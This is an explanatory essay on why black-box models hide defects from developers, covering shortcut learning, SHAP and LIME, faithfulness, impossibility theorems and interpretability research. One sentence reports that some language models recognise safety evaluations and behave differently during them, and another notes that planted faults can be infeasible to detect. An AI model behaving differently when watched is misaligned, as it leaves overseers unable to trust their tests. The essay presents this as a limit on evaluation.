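# The limits of explaining black-box models, and how opacity hides defects from their developers

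## What makes a model a black box, and what counts as a defect

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Developers choose a form for the model, usually a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs match the examples. A model is a black box if people can see its outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them, even when they have every parameter. Large neural networks, which are used in chatbots and most image recognition, are the standard example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of such networks, attributes this opacity to developers specifying how a model learns but not what it learns.

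A model can give right answers for a bad reason. If nobody can follow its computation, the developers may discover this defect only when the answers start to go wrong.

### Where opacity comes from

People call a model opaque for three different reasons. The first is secrecy, which publication fixes. A bank that refuses to publish its credit-scoring formula keeps it opaque to applicants, though any statistician on the bank's staff could read it. The second is lack of expertise, which education fixes. Someone who cannot program, for example, could not follow the published code of a weather model. The third is that the computation is too large, and too unlike human reasoning, for anyone to follow, including experts with full access.

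Jenna Burrell drew these distinctions in 2016, and attributed the opacity of machine learning itself to a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) sets aside secrecy and missing expertise and asks what skilled people with full access would still have to know. She answers that they would have to know which algorithm the program carries out (functional transparency), how the code carries it out (structural transparency), and what happened in a particular run, on specific hardware and data (run transparency). Having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having another.

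The developers of a neural network have a good deal of this knowledge. They know the training procedure, since they wrote it, and they have all the parameters. But they lack an account of the algorithm that training produced. A network consists of many small units, called neurons, that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a number. Creel notes that in a smaller network, one could trace every neuron's response to an image through to the final classification and still not know why the network got the image right or how much each neuron contributed. In a large network, a person could not even complete the trace by hand. A network with a billion parameters does roughly a billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it produces. At one multiplication a second, a person would need almost 32 years to check the calculations for a single word or fragment, and still wouldn't know why the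 network produced it.

### Defects, and why a test can miss them

A defect is a fault in the training data, in the model, or in the inputs it receives in use that causes the model to make errors, or to be right for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted defects in image classifiers to see whether explanations would expose them. Their paper, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorts defects into three classes by where they enter.

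- Data contamination is a fault in the training examples or their labels. If every bird in the training photographs appears against a blue sky, the model can learn to associate blue sky with the label "bird".
- Model contamination is a fault in the parameters, such as a programming error that resets some of them to their starting values.
- Test-time contamination is a fault in the inputs that arrive once the model is in use, for instance when software adjusts the brightness of the training images but not of the later ones.

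Resetting a large share of the parameters wrecks a model's accuracy, so almost any test will reveal it. The blue sky is harder to catch because it makes the model look better. It is a shortcut, also called a "spurious correlation", which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

Developers normally check a model with a held-out test, in which they set aside some examples before training and measure the model's accuracy on them afterwards. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it is much less effective at catching one that relies on shortcuts.

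Suppose a hospital collects chest X-rays from 500 ill and 500 healthy patients. Staff on one ward, where most of the ill patients lie, put a small metal tag at the edge of the film. The tag appears on 475 X-rays of ill patients and 25 of healthy ones. A model that ignores the lungs and answers "ill" whenever it detects a tag is right about 475 ill patients and 475 healthy ones, or 95% of the total. If the developers hold out 200 of these X-rays at random for testing, about 95 of the 100 ill patients and 5 of the 100 healthy ones will have a tag, so the model will again score about 95%. That score is correct, but it doesn't reveal that the model ignores the lungs, because the test X-rays were tagged in the same way as the rest.

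At a second hospital, where half the patients are again ill but tags are unrelated to illness, the model would do no better than chance. If a share $p$ of the X-rays there have a tag, the model is right about a share $p$ of the ill patients and $1-p$ of the healthy ones, which averages to one half for any $p$. Worse, a model that based its predictions on the lungs and was right 90% of the time at both hospitals would have scored lower than the tag detector on the held-out test.

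In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages, but an explanation of one prediction showed that it was based on header words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Deleting the headers did not fully solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters.

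Testing language models poses additional problems. Their training text covers so much of the web that it can include test questions, which inflates the scores. Some models have also learned to recognise the signs of a safety evaluation and behave differently during one. Barez and colleagues list both problems among the limits of judging a model by its outputs. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, calls the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

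### Many models fit the same data

The tag detector and a good lung reader could easily have had the same score. That is common enough to have a name. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one killing. The Rashomon set is the set of models, within some chosen family $F$, that perform about as well as the best one. With $L(f)$ for the expected error of a model $f$, $f^*$ for the best model in the family and $\epsilon$ for a small tolerance, it is

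$$R(\epsilon) = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}.$$

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show how much models with similar accuracy can differ. They fitted seven kinds of model to a credit dataset to predict who would default on a loan, and all seven were between about 70% and 74% accurate. They then scrambled one input at a time for four of the best and measured how much worse each model got. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the error measure by 18% for a large collection of decision trees, but by only 1% for a sum of simple risk scores. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the error measure by 23% for a third model and didn't change it for the sum of risk scores.

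So accuracy on a dataset does not settle what a model relies on. Developers usually can't list all the similarly accurate models and pick the one whose predictions rest on the best reasons. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes finding the whole set as computationally infeasible and works with a sample from it. Exhaustive search is possible for some restricted families of models, but nobody can do it for large neural networks. Rudin and colleagues report programs that list every good decision tree below a certain complexity, often within minutes.

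### Kinds of explanation

If accuracy does not show what a model relies on, the obvious remedy is to examine directly how it makes its predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, while a complex model needs a simpler approximation. When a separate method produces this approximation after training, it is called a post hoc explanation.

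The most widely used post hoc explanations are feature attributions, which score each part of the input for its contribution to the output. The oldest way to compute them uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, divides an image into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum of only a handful of patches to these outputs, counting the variants closest to the original most heavily. The fitted weights serve as the explanation. They describe the model's behaviour near that one image and may be quite wrong elsewhere. They also depend on the choice of parts. For example, a list of patches cannot show that a model labels photographs "retro" because of an overall sepia tint.

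SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are available, and $F$ now for the set of all features. Feature $i$ then gets the score

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

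which is the average difference that adding the feature makes, over all the orders in which one could add the features. Say an X-ray model puts the risk of illness at 50% with no information, 80% with the tag alone, 60% with a shadow on the lung alone, and 95% with both. Adding the tag first raises the risk by 30 points, and adding it second raises it by 35, so the tag gets 32.5. The shadow adds 15 or 10, so it gets 12.5. Together they account for the whole rise of 45 points. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scoring rule satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the scores add up in this way. The price is computation. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so in practice SHAP programs approximate.

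Concept methods explain a model's output using concepts people have words for instead of pixels. The researcher collects examples of a concept, such as stripes, and finds the direction in which they shift the network's activations, the values its neurons take while processing an input. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) then measures how fast the score for a class, such as "zebra", rises as the activations move in that direction. A researcher could use this method to test the X-ray model for the concept "tag", but would have to think of tags first.

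Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused a behaviour. For the X-ray model, it should return films with tags on them. Most attribution methods don't examine the network's internal computation. Mechanistic interpretability studies that computation directly. Some researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether the activations contain certain information. Others use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Others look for circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out one identifiable computation. In the strict sense used by Barez and colleagues, a study is mechanistic only if the researchers also intervene, for example by switching off a component and checking that the behaviour changes as predicted. A probe alone shows only that the information is present, and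 the network may not use it.

Finally, developers can avoid needing a stand-in by using an inherently interpretable model, one whose own computation a person can follow. For the credit data, Rudin and colleagues give a decision tree with seven end points, and a table for converting each of eleven features into a score and adding up the scores. If a decision tree for X-rays began by asking "Is there a tag?", a radiologist would reject it on first reading. Rudin and colleagues claim more generally that people can understand the flaws in an understandable model, while the flaws in a black box are hidden.

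### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be convincing and wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose one heat map for the tag detector highlights the lungs, which a doctor would find convincing, and another highlights a scrap of metal at the edge of the film, which looks like a malfunction. Only the second map is faithful, so it is the one that helps in finding the defect.

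People therefore cannot check faithfulness by eye. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. It is also weak evidence of faithfulness if users make better decisions with explanations than without. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the model works.

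Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. In erasure, they remove the part of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Blanking out the lungs in the X-ray doesn't change the tag detector's answer, which shows that the plausible map is unfaithful. When the explanation is itself a small model, researchers can also measure its fidelity, which is how often its outputs match the original's. But a small model that read the lungs with 95% accuracy, and made its mistakes independently of the tag detector, would agree with the tag detector on 90.5% of the first hospital's X-rays while describing a completely different computation.

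Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation simpler than the model will be faithful everywhere, because simplifying loses information. They ask researchers to judge how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks and inputs, and they want claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" held to the same standard. Many researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes at a given step in a language network, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the available tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, that their results vary across tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness is still an open problem.

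### The argument and its premises

With these terms in place, the case against black-box models in safety-relevant work is short:

1. A held-out test usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it shares that data's faults.
2. An explanation of how the model reaches its outputs could reveal those faults.
3. The most capable models are the ones that people can explain least.
4. So faults in the most capable models persist unnoticed.

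The first premise is the safest, since the X-ray arithmetic alone shows how it can happen, though not how often. The second requires both that the explanation be faithful and that a person recognise the fault in it. A metal tag is easy to recognise, but a slight difference in contrast between two scanners might go unnoticed even on a perfectly faithful map. The third is disputed. Lundberg and Lee assumed that the highest accuracy on large modern datasets often comes from models that even experts struggle to interpret, whereas Rudin and colleagues deny that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for many problems with noisy tabular data. Neither position necessarily applies to the other's kind of data.

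Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that developers have no other way to find the faults, and they have several. They can test the model on data from a different source, such as the second hospital, where the tag detector fails at once. They can run stress tests that deliberately alter inputs, such as pasting a tag onto a healthy patient's X-ray to see whether the answer flips. They can also audit the data without touching the model. Anyone who counted tags against diagnoses would find 475 against 25 in an afternoon. Creel describes another method, used by cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey. They ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding mistakes that their field had not known about.

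All of these methods have gaps. An audit or a stress test requires somebody to suspect the tag. Testing on new data does not, but the data must come from a source without the same fault, and a drop in accuracy does not show what caused it. Explanations are attractive because they might reveal a fault nobody had thought to look for, before the model reaches a second hospital.

The disagreement over how much weight to give that is partly philosophical. Paul Humphreys argued in 2004 that where scientists cannot get rid of opacity, they should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel replies that trial and error requires a way to recognize errors, and that many computations have no independent check. Creel's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where software keeps about 100 collisions out of the 600 million detected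 each second and discards the rest. Physicists there have considered giving this job to a neural network, but if it discarded the wrong collisions, the evidence of the mistake would be lost too.

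## What mathematical results say about the limits of explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation simpler than a model would be faithful to it everywhere. Researchers have since proved limits of this kind. What the proofs establish depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. It may be a smaller program, a set of scores, a ranking of features, or a few features that are enough to determine the model's output, and a limit proved for one of these may not apply to the others.

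### A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves the most general theorem. Rao treats a model $f$ and its explanation $g$ as functions from inputs to outputs, and measures the complexity of each by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed constant. The theorem is that if $K(g) < K(f) - c$, where the constant $c$ depends only on the language, then $g(x) \neq f(x)$ for at least one input $x$.

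To prove it, suppose that $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input. Then they would be the same function, and the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. So $K(f)$ could be no larger than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption. The result follows almost directly from the definition of "shortest program".

Because the theorem assumes so little about the model, it guarantees only that a simpler explanation will disagree with the model on at least one input. A version of the tag detector could answer "ill" whenever an X-ray has a tag, except on one particular X-ray, where it does the opposite. If that X-ray's pixels follow no pattern, writing them down might take a million bits, so the shortest program for the model is about a million bits longer than the program for the tag rule. The explanation "it answers 'ill' when there is a tag" is therefore far simpler than the model and, as the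 theorem requires, wrong. But the error affects only one input out of more than anyone could list, and developers can still learn from the explanation that the model relies on the tag, which is what they need to know.

Rao also shows that the error must have at least a certain size, but this minimum is only the smallest difference that two distinct outputs can have. That means one wrong label for a classifier, or a discrepancy in the sixth decimal place for a model that prints probabilities to six places. The proof also doesn't help anyone find the input where the error occurs. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general, so developers usually can't work out how much simpler than the model their explanation is. Short programs can also be hard to understand. Someone can read a ten-line encryption routine in a minute and still be unable to predict what it will do to a message.

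The same paper makes stronger claims that need more caution. Several concern Lipschitz functions, whose output can change by at most some amount $L$ per unit of change in the input. Rao's claim that short explanations of any such function must have at least a certain error is false as stated, since a constant function is Lipschitz and a one-line program reproduces it perfectly. Rao also shows how to explain a Lipschitz function to any desired accuracy by dividing the input space into small boxes and recording one value for each. With ten slices per feature, that takes 100 boxes for two features and ten billion for ten. The method is sound, but it only shows what length is sufficient, and another explanation may be much shorter.

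### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

Developers often want to know something specific about a model, such as whether it uses the tag, but rarely ask for a complete replica of it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied how well feature attributions answer such specific questions. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties, both of which sound desirable.

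- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over a baseline. The baseline $\mu$ is a set of reference inputs, such as the training data, or a single one, such as a black image. In symbols, $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, then each feature gets the score it would have got from its own function alone.

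SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

Completeness ties the scores to a comparison with the baseline, but users mostly want to know what would happen if the input changed a little. With a single feature and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution at $x = 1$ to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose one model's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 at $x = 1$, while a second model is $f(x) = x$. Both get an attribution of 1 at $x = 1$, but raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the first model's output to 0.8 and raises the second's to 1.1. If these were credit models and $x$ were the size of a deposit, an applicant who saw only the score could not tell whether to save more or less.

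The theorem generalises this. A user has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near $x$, say "decreasing" and "increasing", and chooses between them by any rule that takes only the attributions at $x$ as its input. The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps the first hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly switches to the second, both taken for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. For rich enough models,

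$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Guessing already achieves this. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of one half each, and always answering "increasing" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The proof relies on the freedom to change the model far from $x$. Part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of $x$, so one can change the function outside that neighbourhood until the comparison with the baseline yields any chosen score, whatever the function does near $x$. A function that increases near $x$ and one that decreases there can therefore have the same score. The user's rule receives identical attributions in both cases, so it returns "increasing" with the same probability $\tau$. Its sensitivity is then at most $\tau$ and its specificity at most $1 - \tau$.

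The theorem requires two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood, though a single training example there is enough. The class of possible models must also contain the bent functions. This holds for neural networks of reasonable size but not for linear models, whose attributions are exactly right. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the plain gradient, which the theorem does not cover because it isn't complete, reliably identifies whether a model reacts to sufficiently small changes in a feature.

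The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so SHAP may still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues investigated this possibility in two ways. First, they considered a family of very simple curves, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. At $x = 1$, with a suitable baseline centred on zero, the sign of the attribution contradicts the sign of the slope for at least a quarter of the curves. Second, they trained ten small networks from different random seeds on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then took 20 test examples and asked whether the output would be higher, on average, if a feature went up instead of down, and whether the output reacts unusually strongly to that feature. They obtained the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range and recording the network's output.

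SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. LIME, the gradient, and a smoothed version of the gradient did much better than guessing on only some of the tabular tasks, and every method was close to guessing on images.

The image result is the weaker evidence. Its questions were about single pixels, while the SHAP scores came from blocking out whole groups of pixels, and people who look at a heat map seldom care about one pixel. The tabular result is harder to dismiss, since simpler methods succeeded on some of those networks where SHAP failed. Still, the experiments covered only small networks and two specific questions. They don't show that SHAP is useless for other purposes, such as finding which features raised a prediction above the average, the comparison its scores were designed to describe.

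The paper also shows that running a model repeatedly can answer a well-defined question about its behaviour. This may be the paper's most useful result for anyone looking for defects. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to know whether it shifts by 0.01 or more when the feature rises by up to 0.05. If the output shifts that much at some point, it must also differ from its starting value at every point less than 0.01 away. The dependence is therefore detectable in at least a fifth of the range, and eleven random trials will find it with a probability of over 90%. A model that ignores the feature never causes a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark. That is feasible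 for most models, but the user has to specify the watermark first, as with any stress test.

### Rankings that change on retraining

Many reports on tabular models reduce the attributions to a ranking, with the most important feature at the top. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

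- It is faithful if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is larger.
- It is stable if it stays the same when the developers retrain the model.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair, with no ties.

This vocabulary invites confusion. "Complete" here has nothing to do with scores adding up. "Faithful" is also weaker than in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because it takes the attributions as the truth about the model, which is exactly what Bilodeau and colleagues dispute. (Caraker and colleagues summarise that earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. They can, since SHAP has both.)

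The proof assumes that for two correlated features $j$ and $k$, one trained model gives $j$ the larger attribution and another gives $k$ the larger attribution. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the second model, but a faithful ranking of that model would put $k$ first. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

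The conclusion therefore depends on whether the premise holds. Boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data, show why it might. They consist of many small decision trees that training adds one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. If two columns carry nearly the same information, the first tree picks one more or less by chance and uses most of that information, which leaves little for the other column to add. With a different random seed, the first tree may pick the other one. In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on this dataset and found that the ranking of these two features flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

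Caraker and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. It has 305 theorems and 16 axioms, although the central impossibility result requires only the Rashomon property and none of the axioms. Checking that result adds little because its proof is only a few lines long, but translating the quantitative results into Lean exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. Lean can't establish that the axioms describe real models. Under one axiom, a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. When the researchers measured the ratio of importance to splits, it varied by about 35% around its average for trees with a single split and by about 66% for deeper ones.

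The evidence for the premise itself is a survey of 77 public datasets. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each one and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of the two features. By that definition, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable. This shows that the problem is common, though the threshold is generous because a single pair is enough. Datasets with more features have many more pairs, which probably explains part of why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The datasets also come mostly from a benchmark suite, and a company that had already removed redundant columns might see less instability.

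The order of correlated features becomes unstable only if they are also of similar importance. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lending company, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order stayed stable because age mattered about three times as much. The phrase "no ranking under correlation" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, and the proof supports only "no ranking under the Rashomon property".

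Where the property does hold, it can change the explanation a person receives. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender that has to tell rejected applicants the main reason for the decision. The data included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. The 25 models they compared differed only in their random seed, but for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason depended on which model the lender used.

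The proposed remedy is to train many models, average their attributions, and accept ties. If two features are interchangeable, their averages converge, and they should be reported as tied. On synthetic data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of flips from between 16% and 19% to less than 4%. For the perimeter and area pair, the flip rate was still 30% after averaging over 25 models. The paper reports zero flips at 50, but there were only 50 models to average, so only one result was possible. Training 25 models takes little compute for a table of loans but is hardly an option for a large language model.

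Averaging over models also has a more basic drawback for finding defects, because it describes what the training procedure tends to produce, whereas the hospital will use one particular model. Suppose the ill patients' X-rays show both a metal tag and the edge of a bed rail. Some training runs would produce a model that detects the tag and others one that detects the rail, so the averaged ranking would place the two equally. That ranking is a helpful warning about the data, but a developer who has to predict when the installed model will fail needs to know which of the two it uses. An explanation faithful to that model is enough for this purpose. It does not have to be stable across retraining, so the theorem does not rule it out. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and recommend reporting the single model's scores with a warning when the aim is to debug it.

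Although having multiple good models can be a problem, Rudin and colleagues see them as a reason to expect that a simple one exists. A related problem arises inside a single network, where more than one circuit can seem to account for the same behaviour.

### The cost of computing an explanation

Some explanations, if anyone could compute them, would prove which features determine a model's answer. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values fix the model's answer, whatever values the other features take. For the tag detector, the smallest sufficient reason for an "ill" verdict is the tag. A developer who knew that would be certain that nothing in the lungs could have changed the answer.

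Checking such a guarantee by brute force is impractical. If a model has 100 yes-or-no features and the proposed reason fixes ten of them, the other 90 can take about $10^{27}$ combinations of values. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) show in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that whether a faster method exists depends on the type of model. They compared decision trees, perceptrons (a single weighted sum with a threshold) and multilayer neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

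| Question about a prediction | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features to change to flip the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How small can a sufficient reason be? | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

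A method is "fast" if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them, which most computer scientists think is impossible. In coNP-complete problems the task is to confirm that no solution exists, and in #P-complete problems it is to count the solutions. A $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem would probably remain hard even for someone who could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

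Every question is at least as hard to answer for networks as for the other models, because neurons can act as logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs its weighted sum plus an offset when the result is positive, and zero otherwise. With one input, a weight of $-1$ and an offset of 1, it computes "not". With $n$ inputs, weights of 1 and an offset of $-(n-1)$, it computes "and". A network can therefore encode any logical formula, so determining whether some change of features would alter its output is as hard as determining whether a formula has a solution, the classic NP-complete problem.

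By contrast, finding the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's answer is easy. An algorithm can sort the features by how much each supports the answer, then take them from the top until they guarantee it even if all the others have their least favourable values. Trees are easier to explain on one question and perceptrons on the other, so the results don't give a single ranking of models by explainability. These results concern explanations of single predictions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that even checking whether a set of features is sufficient on every input is hard for perceptrons.

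Exact Shapley values, which SHAP is based on, are hard to compute for the same reason. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that if the features are independent, computing these values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. Half of this follows from completeness. The values add up to the output minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the average. For a yes-or-no network with random inputs, the average output is the share of inputs that get a "yes", so computing it means solving the counting problem in the last row of the table.

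*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) shows that access to a model's internals makes SHAP scores easier to calculate for some types of model. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds fast methods for two common variants of SHAP on linear regression, decision trees, and collections of trees that predict a number. For collections of trees that predict a class, such as random forests, and for several kinds of neural network, it proves the calculation intractable even when the features are independent. The two kinds of tree collection differ because, when a model adds up its trees' predictions, one can calculate the scores for each tree and add those up too, but this doesn't work when the trees decide by majority vote. In practice, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes, people use exact algorithms where a model has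 suitable structure, and otherwise estimate the scores by random sampling or regression.

The hardness results for networks hold even for someone who has every parameter, so secrecy does not explain these obstacles. The results are perhaps the clearest formal counterpart to the kind of opacity that remains after a model is published. But they measure how much computation an explanation takes, and a quick computation can still return an answer that no person can follow. Barceló and colleagues say that they do not offer the definitive notion of interpretability.

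### Worst cases and trained models

A problem counts as intractable if some of its instances are very hard, and trained models may not be among them. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work, and there is direct evidence that it matters for decision trees. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree is NP-complete, yet *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports finding such reasons for trees trained to recognise the digit 1 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Trees are an easier case than networks, however, because a computer can quickly check whether a proposed reason is sufficient for a tree, while the same check for a network is coNP-complete.

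Allowing approximate answers weakens the hardness results further, depending on the type of error that is acceptable. Barceló and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that no fast method can estimate a network's count of "yes" inputs to within a chosen percentage of the true count. But anyone can run a network on 10,000 random inputs and learn the share of "yes" answers to within about one percentage point, however large the network is. Both statements hold because the two kinds of error differ greatly only when the share is tiny. If a network outputs "yes" for one input in a billion, the sample will almost certainly contain none, and the resulting estimate of zero will be nearly perfect in percentage points but miss every "yes" input. This hardly matters for explaining typical predictions, but it matters a great deal when a fault appears only on a rare combination of inputs.

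The worst-case objection is weaker for attributions, because SHAP still did badly when Bilodeau and colleagues tested it on ordinary trained networks. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes the objection more precise for tabular data by working out what a user would have to know about a model before its attributions became informative. The paper starts with the set of all functions the model could be, given the prediction and what the user already knows about the model. It defines an explanation as informative if learning it leaves a less complex set. It measures complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels, so ruling out a few candidates isn't enough.

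Even a correct gradient at one point is not informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because a function with a given slope at that point can behave in almost any way very close by. The gradient becomes informative once the user knows that the slopes and curvature are small everywhere. SHAP scores are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. A counterfactual explanation, which gives a nearby input that would have received a different answer, is informative if the model is Lipschitz.

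Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) reach a similar condition by another route in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They attribute the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues to its very general assumptions about the model, and study smooth models instead. They consider attribution methods that are complete and linear, give zero to features the model never uses, and change only slightly when the model does. The scores from any such method differ from the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline by at most an amount proportional to the model's greatest curvature. For a linear model, the two are equal. This fits the guess of Bilodeau and colleagues that gradients did better on tabular data because the networks there were simpler. But the bound also grows with the number of features, so a curvature that gives a useful bound with ten features may give a meaningless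 one for an image with a million pixels.

An attribution may well be informative about a particular trained network if someone establishes how smooth the network is. Developers can investigate this, but an outside auditor who receives only a prediction and its explanation can't. Günther and colleagues doubt that, in that situation, current local explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. They suggest that developers also disclose how smooth or simple the model is, or guarantee that each explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

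Even a well-informed developer can't dismiss the worst case when someone has chosen it on purpose. A person who wants to hide a fault will look for a model that is hard to explain, and results in cryptography show that some planted faults can be infeasible to detect.

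## What researchers find when they look inside neural networks

Many companies publish their models' parameters, so anyone can look inside an ordinary trained network. The parameters are billions of numbers such as 0.0137, arranged in large tables, with nothing to indicate what any of them is for.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by researchers at Anthropic, describes an ambitious hope that mechanistic interpretability will let people read a network the way they read a computer program. The natural place to start is the weights, the parameters that set how strongly one neuron affects another, because they are the same for every input. But a weight shows only that activity in one neuron raises or lowers activity in another. To explain the connection, the reader has to know what the two neurons stand for.

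Some neurons are easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers found edge detectors in the early layers of an image network in 2014, and that others soon found neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in the image network Inception v1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If the X-ray model had a large weight between a polysemantic neuron and the answer "ill", nobody could tell from the weight which of the things the neuron responds to was affecting the diagnosis.

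### Superposition

Polysemantic neurons would be unsurprising if networks stored concepts as patterns across several neurons, which researchers call distributed representation. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Each neuron takes part in two concepts, so looking at one neuron at a time is confusing, even though each pair has one meaning. But if a cat sits on a chair, all three neurons fire, and the pattern would be the same if there were also bread.

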